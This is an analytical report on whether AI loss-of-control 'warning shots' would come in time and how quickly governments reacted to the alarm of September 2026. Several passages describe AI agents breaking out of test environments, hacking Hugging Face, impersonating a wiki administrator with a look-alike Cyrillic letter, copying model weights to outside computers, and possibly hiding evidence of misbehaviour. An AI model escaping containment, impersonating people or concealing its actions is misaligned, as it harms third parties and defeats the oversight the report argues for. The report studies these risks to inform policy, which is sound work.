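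Loss of control comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks cases by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Milder cases have already happened. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which AI agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions, such as breaking into websites. A case that nobody could interrupt would probably require AI that was very good at hacking and hiding, so it might come after the point of no return.

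Evidence that AI was accelerating research would be the most direct sign that a takeoff was starting. But it would probably reach the public as a graph with wide error bars, which is unlikely to frighten many politicians.

### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it, but only 10 percent did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

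Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it, so nobody will laugh at them.

Yudkowsky expects no clear warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He says there may be signs that it is close, but they are "always going to be arguable". One reason is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming, and people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain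 a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one.

Milestones also become less convincing as warnings once AI reaches them, because people decide that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other proposed signs, including playing Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI has now done all of these without most people ever agreeing that AGI must be close.

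Expert surveys are not much help either. Yudkowsky cites one in which researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. A random subset, asked about every task instead, gave even odds within 44 years. A reader pointed out that the order of the questions may explain some of the gap, but that hardly makes the forecasts more trustworthy.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, extends the argument to accidents and disasters. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, but people have usually dismissed the cases as rare or contrived, or said that the model was perhaps only playing a role. If each new attempt is slightly more competent than the last, none may ever seem like news.

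The chapter also argues that any disaster people survive will come from fairly weak AI, so they may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, yet governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous.

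This is a convincing prediction that experts will keep disagreeing, but it is less convincing about governments, which do not need every expert to agree. The ozone negotiators signed a treaty while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. Persuading the leaders of two countries and a few of their advisers might be enough to halt the largest AI projects.

Fire alarms also have to be installed, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that people obey them because they have practised since childhood. Governments could similarly agree in advance to halt when a measurement reaches a certain level, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

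### Why smaller failures might come first

The opposing view is that gradual progress will provide plenty of warnings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, someone will build slightly less powerful AI that is already changing the world. If so, many AIs should try something smaller and fail before any AI is able to seize control of a country. Companies also use each generation of AI in thousands of different settings, so a dangerous tendency has many chances to appear while people can still correct it.

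The incidents of 2026 support this view because agents got out of their test environments well before AI could do research without people. Even an ignored failure can be useful later. For example, the voluntary guidelines that followed Three Mile Island helped negotiators write the Chernobyl conventions.

One good reason for doubt is that engineers learn from a failure only if they can find its cause. NASA traced the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to a probable fault in some wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and most of its later missions succeeded. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, an AI company usually retrains a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning why it happened. The warnings may then stop even though the danger remains.

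The other reason is that AI's abilities develop unevenly. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a machine that needs three abilities to match people fully. By the time it gains the third, it may be far better than people at the first two. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but poor at planning might cause only clumsy incidents for years, then become very dangerous soon after its planning improves. So smaller failures will probably come first, but they may not grow in proportion to the danger.

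### Judging a warning before it happens

Researchers who want a halt to the race for superintelligence have proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action. The criteria can be tested on two hypothetical incidents.

In the first scenario, criminals use an AI agent to take over the control systems of a large city's waterworks. The tap water is unsafe for nine days, and sixty people die. In the second, an AI company discovers that an unreleased model it uses for its own research has copied its weights to rented computers in two other countries. Engineers delete the copies after four days. Nobody is hurt, and the company describes the event in a technical report five weeks later.

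| Criterion | What it means | Waterworks attack | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | It could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible afterwards | Yes | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | No |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Weakened by the late report |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Only slightly | For most politicians |
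| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Doubtful | Yes |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Available response | Someone has a suitable policy ready | For water security | Partly |

The waterworks attack would dominate the news everywhere. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, caused queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House, even though it damaged no equipment. But people are used to cyberattacks, and they would blame the criminals or any foreign government behind them. Waterworks would likely improve their security, and cities would probably spend more on AI tools to defend themselves.

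The escape shows the larger danger much more clearly, but most people would never hear of it. Its value as a warning would depend on a few officials who understood what the model had done and could act without public pressure. Even they might miss it if the company called it a software fault.

Some of the criteria conflict. People are more likely to have a policy ready for an event they have predicted, but such an event will surprise fewer of them. A later incident would show the danger better but leave less time, and a huge disaster could keep governments so busy with the damage that they ignored AI development. The criteria also have no weights, so nobody can add them up. They are still useful for finding the weak point in a scenario. For the escaped model, it is that few people outside the company would know, and reporting rules could change that.

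### What could hide the start

Companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, and they do not have to sell them at all. A company at the start of a takeoff would have good reason to keep its best model to itself, since customers would use up chips it could use for research and competitors could study the model. The products on sale might then improve at an ordinary pace while the company pulled far ahead. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that companies can run their AI with vastly more computing power than outsiders can afford, so they can get more out of the same model.

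METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example of how much can stay hidden even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR access that few outsiders have had, but it kept the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A government would need roughly this information to judge whether a takeoff was near.

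METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is partly reasonable. If the secret were a better training method, publishing it could shorten the time available to everyone. That is a reason not to tell the public, but a company could still show the evidence to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to demand the evidence.

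The timing is also worrying. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

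The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. No takeoff had begun in July, so the delay probably did little harm. But in the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's model, a company's software would double about eleven times in the first 113 days after full automation. Those doublings would have taken almost three years at the pace before full automation.

Even when evidence is published, people can disagree about what it means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from a similar figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. When Anthropic reported that staff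 felt four times as productive with its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought an acceleration might have begun but it was too early to tell.

Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

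Companies can also be slow to disclose accidents. In one incident Moody describes, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some impersonated the site's administrator by replacing a letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. In October, METR warned that AI systems could start to hide evidence of their misbehaviour, in which case even the developer might not know what there was to report.

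### Reports and measurements that would reveal it

In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare to require reports on very large training runs and deployments, and to measure how far leading developers had automated their own research. Measuring automation is probably more important for spotting a takeoff, because a software intelligence explosion could happen without any unusually large training run and so might not show up in a register of large runs.

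A useful monthly report from an AI company to a regulator could be short. It would give the best internal model's scores on tests that the regulator kept secret, the share of experiments that AI had designed and run without human direction, and the amount of computing power the company now needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount had been halving every six months and began to halve every two months, the software would be improving three times as fast. Companies would object to revealing this figure because competitors would want it, so the regulator would need very good security.

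A short takeoff could be over before statistics clearly showed that progress had sped up. Even after a year of faster progress at Anthropic, METR's estimates of the acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. Counting the work that AI does unaided would give an earlier but less certain signal, because a company might automate a lot of routine work without progressing much faster. The company could reduce the uncertainty by withholding AI from a few randomly chosen projects for a month and comparing them with projects that still use it.

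Accidents need a separate reporting rule with a deadline measured in days. The nuclear notification convention lets the government of the country where an accident happens judge whether it matters abroad. An AI rule could avoid that flaw by listing events that companies must always report, such as any model copying its weights without permission. In July 2026 METR proposed ways for independent researchers to investigate such incidents, including the access they would need and how they should share their findings. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only check on a company that files false reports.

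Reviewing all this information takes people and time. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a description of METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced", unable to build tests fast enough or to answer every request from companies and governments. If companies reported quarterly and officials took a month to study each report, a change early in one quarter could go unnoticed for four months.

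Governments would also need to decide beforehand how they would respond to a worrying result. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

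So Cotra and Anthropic read the same rule differently, and Anthropic changed its answer within about a week. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. A threshold that a government set and measured would be harder to change, although a government that wanted to win a race might change it too.

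### When a shock speeds up the race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but these facts had not worried them much. Sputnik did, because a rocket that could reach orbit could probably also carry a warhead to an American city. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but this reassured few people.

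Sputnik meets most of the criteria for a warning shot. It was sudden and unexpected, it made a strong impression, and everybody knew who had launched it. But it made Americans want more rockets, and within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to put large sums into science education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead, but by then it had committed to a huge build-up.

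States took longer to agree on restraint. They agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, more than nine years after the launch. Despite their competition, the nuclear powers did cooperate in the meantime by pausing their tests in the autumn of 1958. But the pause grew out of fear of fallout, which harmed people whichever country had set off the bomb.

A startling AI capability would probably affect governments much as Sputnik did. If a Chinese system suddenly found flaws in every major Western computer network, American officials would see that their rival had a powerful tool and would want one too. Published evidence of AI-accelerated research could have the same effect. If an audit showed that an American company had tripled its rate of progress, Washington might decide to slow the company down, or Beijing might decide to steal its models.

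Loss of control is the shock most likely to encourage restraint, because it shows that the technology can harm whoever owns it. Even then, each government might blame the other's carelessness. If an AI escaped from a Chinese company and damaged Chinese banks, American officials might decide that China could not be trusted with AI and that their own companies should hurry. They would be more likely to see a common danger if they knew that American systems had recently failed in the same way.

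Relations between states before the shock would also matter. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) they agreed that if the United States may one day need a global treaty on superintelligence, it should stop antagonising China. Officials who already exchange reports on accidents would have some basis for judging whether a sudden advance was an attack, a breakthrough or a system its owners could no longer control.

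## How quickly states have responded to alarms about AI

Governments have faced several alarms about AI, so there is some direct evidence of how fast they react. Leaders have issued declarations within days or months, but binding rules have taken years. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to how their companies develop AI.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It showed millions of people how capable AI had become without causing a disaster, and some regulators reacted within months. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return four weeks later. Chinese regulators published draft rules for public AI services in April. The final rules took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT came out.

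The main international response took longer. On 1 November 2023, 336 days after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged in a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries included the United States and China. Counted from 30 May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the response took 155 days. Britain announced the summit about a week after that statement. States took almost exactly as long to adopt the nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl, but those were treaties, while the governments at Bletchley promised only to cooperate on research and to meet again.

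The summit led to some lasting work, including an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The political agreement was weaker. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

American policy had changed even more abruptly. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers report very large training runs to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue an order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke that order in a day.

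### A treaty that began before the alarm

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the treaty did not begin as a response to ChatGPT. The members negotiated with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. They finished the text in March 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, 645 days after ChatGPT's release.

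Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. It enters into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, fewer than five had done so.

The convention requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities, but each party can choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence. It also largely excludes research on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. An AI takeoff could fall mostly under that exception, because a company might use its best models for its own research for months before releasing them.

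The European Union has a stricter law, but it also took a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, the makers of the most capable models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These requirements took effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, even though legislators already had a finished proposal to work from.

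### The alarm of September 2026

The next big alarm came from several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got out of their test environments. That summer, agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that he thought at least one had already happened.

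Some of the warnings that followed came from the people building the technology. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", or coordinate a slowdown in developing the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The heads of competing companies very rarely ask for a slowdown in their own industry, so this probably impressed politicians more than another technical report would have.

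Amodei's call gives the clearest date from which to count, although AFP described an outcry that was already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Amodei's call |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown | 0 |
| 14 September | The UN human rights chief appeals for urgent action | 2 |
| 20 September | American and Chinese officials discuss a channel for AI concerns | 8 |
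| 21 September | Leaders publish "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" | 9 |
| 22 September | Trump rejects international control of AI | 10 |
| 23 September | The Security Council hears from AI company heads | 11 |
| 25 September | The White House announces a channel for AI incidents | 13 |
| 9 November | France publishes the Paris Call | 58 |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI again in Shenzhen | 68 |

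The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote an appeal to both governments and companies. According to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, he wanted countries to press companies to limit the use of AI to improve itself until researchers had made this safe. His request directly addressed a software intelligence explosion, and few of the governments that spoke later that month went as far.

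A week after Türk's appeal, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) links this warning to the Hugging Face hack. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last annual address to world leaders, taking up Amodei's idea within ten days.

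### What the heads of state signed

Norway and Finland led the effort behind the leaders' declaration. The version on the President of the Republic of Finland's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister are both on it, as is the Commission's president. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the count had reached 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

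The leaders mentioned AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They asked companies to develop safety procedures that include mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

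The third request is the most ambitious, because such an institution could give governments an agreed moment to act. But the leaders named no thresholds, set no deadline and offered no money. They committed themselves to very little, which helps explain why they could publish the text only nine days after Amodei's call.

The number of original signatories matters less than the absence of the Security Council's five permanent members, which are home to nearly all the leading AI companies. Britain and France were absent even though both took a prominent part in the Security Council debate two days later.

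The countries that did sign could still do a lot without American or Chinese consent. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The European Union and the other signatories together are a large market, so a company would probably accept some testing to keep selling there. The signatories have less power over models that a company uses only for its own research. A small country acting alone might also lose access to useful AI without changing what AI companies in California do.

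### The Security Council listens

France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Amodei and Altman spoke, as did Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked. Altman told the Council that people "could lose control of the future to AI", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for tests. Brakel adds that Amodei and Altman also proposed on-site inspectors. Disputes over inspection delayed a nuclear test ban for years, so an offer of inspection from two of the leading companies is significant. However, the offer does not bind their governments, and Brakel warned that politicians must not give the companies protection from lawsuits in return.

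Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. Trump had said much the same the day before. The Security Council can impose duties on every country in a single evening, but not over an American veto, so the meeting could produce little beyond speeches.

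Britain proposed a different forum, the G20. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would make AI control central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. One advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China and most other large economies already belong to it. But its leaders normally meet late in the year, so a text from a British summit might come more than a year after Amodei's call. The text would not be legally binding, and the United States would have to agree to it.

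France tried again in November with a text that covered both governments and companies. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants committed to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation", beginning with a common way to evaluate the most capable models and manage their risks. They said immediate results on incident reporting and verification were urgent, but 58 days after Amodei's call, they were still promising to set up the framework for that work.

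### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, moved faster with each other than at the UN. On Sunday 20 September, their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing arrangement for trade talks. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, so it was the first only within those talks.

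The White House announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue on 25 September, 13 days after Amodei's call. That is very fast for an agreement between rivals, but the alarm may not have been the main reason for it. Trade negotiators were already meeting, and Xi Jinping's visit had given officials a deadline. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials had announced the plan before the two presidents met.

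Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The content of these guardrails is unclear. According to RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, Trump described an agreement to work out joint safety measures, so the measures apparently did not exist yet.

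The most definite result concerned weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both presidents wanted people to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he first said that the understanding covered "any military decisions" AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version might allow a drone to choose its own target in the middle of a battle. Borenstein and Peltz report that in August a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians after apparently picking its target autonomously.

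The understanding extends an earlier one, from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much in the new understanding, since no general wants to lose command of a major operation. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

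Meanwhile, the two governments were still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to EconoTimes, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI when he was in Shenzhen, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. So Trump's position had not changed in the 58 days since he rejected international control at the UN. Xi's request is harder to interpret. It may be sincere, but a country that is behind in a race also has an interest in slowing the leader.

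The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Law that already exists

Four days after Amodei's call, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company leaders' warnings required urgent international legal efforts. States do not always need a new treaty to act, because existing law offers a starting point that would not take years of negotiation.

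In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice decided in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships. The judgment contains the useful rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

Lawyers could apply this to AI. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its agents has broken into hospital computers in Canada, and tells the US government. Even without signing anything new, the government would arguably have to warn Canada and take reasonable steps to stop the agent. Canada could demand this on the first day of the crisis.

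To use the rule, however, Canada would need to show that the American government knew about the agent, and a government that never asks its companies what they are doing may know very little. States also disagree about how far such duties apply to computer networks. The most important limit is that the rule deals with a harmful act that a state knows about, so it would be much harder to use against a company that was training a dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone.

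Existing law could support warnings and emergency help, which states have also agreed to in new treaties. It offers much less basis for stopping research.

### How fast national governments can make rules

The United States might also limit its own companies without any agreement. By 4 December 2026, 83 days after Amodei's call, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None had become law.

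| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

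All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a takeoff, because evaluators inside a company could see its unreleased models and the government could order the company to slow down. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come too late if a company's internal research were the main danger.

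Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed. Even if the new Congress moved remarkably fast and enacted the bill on 12 February 2027, 153 days after Amodei's call, most of the measures would not begin until August 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in November, the evaluators will start work after the takeoff has begun.

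A delay is reasonable because a new regulator has to hire people who understand AI, write detailed rules and give companies time to comply. But Congress could require companies to report serious incidents from the first day and leave licences until later. It has acted much faster after events that frightened its members. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress approved the bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. Both laws passed with little time for scrutiny, and the surveillance powers have been controversial ever since.

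California has shown that a smaller government can move first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one exactly a year later. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026, 94 days after he signed it. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California is home to several of the leading AI companies, so its law covers much of the industry. But a state cannot negotiate with China, and it would struggle to stop a company from moving its most dangerous work elsewhere.

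### Was September 2026 a fair test?

Conditions in September 2026 were in some ways unusually good for a fast response. Most of the leaders were already in New York for the UN General Assembly, the Security Council was in session, and Xi was about to visit Washington. If agents had hacked Hugging Face in late December, governments would probably have taken weeks to arrange the same meetings. The declaration and the incident channel may therefore make governments look faster than they usually are.

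In other ways, the alarm was too mild to show what states can do. The Hugging Face hack did not kill anyone or shut down a country's hospitals, and most people probably never noticed it. Many leaders were reacting to predictions of a disaster rather than to a disaster. In Oliver Guest's terms, the governments of Norway and Finland may have reached a risk awareness moment, but Trump had not. The response is weak evidence of what the US government would do after an AI system had caused thousands of deaths.

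It is also too early to call the response slow. By 5 December, 84 days had passed since Amodei's call. The experts who wrote the two nuclear accident conventions had not yet met 84 days after Chernobyl, but they finished both texts less than four weeks after they began.

The experts of 1986, however, already had instructions to draft two specific agreements, and the Soviet Union wanted them to succeed. Governments gave no one similar instructions in 2026. The leaders who signed the September declaration asked UN members only to explore creating an institution, and the country with the strongest AI companies opposed new international rules from the start.

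The September alarm is therefore a reasonable test of one kind of warning, an incident that experts find alarming but that does little visible damage. Such incidents matter because they are among the warnings most likely to come while people can still prevent something worse. Governments responded to this one with meetings, a planned channel for emergencies and a broad promise about weapons. They lacked American consent to limits on AI development, and faster diplomacy would not have secured it.

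## Which agreements would fit into the time left

Leaders responded to the alarm of September 2026 within days, but they mostly agreed to keep talking. Agreeing on limits to how companies train AI would take longer. Oliver Guest, who coined the term "risk awareness moment", has made the most detailed forecast of how much longer.

### A forecast of four years

In 2023 Guest studied a possible agreement that would include the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI beyond human control, based on signs such as how much computing power the runs would use. Inspectors would check compliance, as would monitoring devices in AI chips, and members would not sell these chips to countries that stayed out.

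Guest started from how long states had taken to reach earlier agreements. He sorted those agreements into five overlapping groups and gave the more relevant groups more weight.

| Group of past agreements | Weight | Mean time in years | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
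| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Agreements among many states since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| The same, but only on security and at a great power's proposal | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

The safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that a country is not secretly making nuclear weapons, contribute 1.88 years to the 4.54-year average, though they have a fifth of the weight. Without them the average would be about 3.3 years. They are relevant because an AI agreement would need inspectors too, but Guest timed them differently, from the day a country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until its safeguards were in force. The other groups are timed from the first formal talks or written proposal to signature. No group's timing starts with a shock, and no group includes failed negotiations.

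Guest then adjusted the average, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than their predecessors had. He also allowed for delays, because AI is somewhat harder to check than nuclear weapons and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. He estimated four years from a risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. He thought it 70 percent likely that within six months of signature the agreement would be in force or states would mostly be following it informally.

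The four years apply only if the two governments negotiate seriously, and Guest put the chance of that at about 40 percent. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would decide what they wanted by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Even that figure assumed that officials and the public in both countries had become aware of the risk, and that at least ten specialists were working hard for the agreement.

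### Would four years be soon enough?

Guest left that question open. The Bristol AI Safety Centre's best guess was at least a 40 percent chance of enough time to put such an agreement into practice before it became useless. Guest's own 40 percent was for willingness. If the two were independent, the chance of having both willingness and time would be only about 16 percent.

The Bristol centre would have guessed one to two years for talks, but it used Guest's estimate of four because he had done more research. It gave a 60 percent chance that policymakers would have a "risk awareness moment" by 2026. If that moment came in 2026, four years of talks and up to a year of preparation for inspections would lead to a working agreement in about 2031.

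The centre compared this with the arrival of *transformative AI*, which it defined as AI that could make the world economy grow by more than 20 percent a year. It took a median arrival date of 2045 from a review of forecasts. It thought that about two years before then, people would probably depend on AI too heavily to regulate it, so in the median case states had until 2043. These dates would have left states twelve years to spare, but the centre did not calculate its 40 percent figure from them.

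Those dates now seem to leave much less time to spare. If Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 to seek this agreement, Guest's range would put the signing between December 2028 and December 2034. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could well surpass top human experts before 2028. If it does, even the fastest agreement in Guest's range would come a year too late to govern that step.

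The White House has not had a risk awareness moment either. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Guest had thought there was a 70 percent chance that a risk awareness moment among American officials would lead to one among Chinese officials within a year. So far Xi has been more willing than Trump to ask for joint safety measures, whatever his motives. Guest also thought one worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other incentives to join. But it is hard to see what China could offer the United States in return for giving up its lead in AI.

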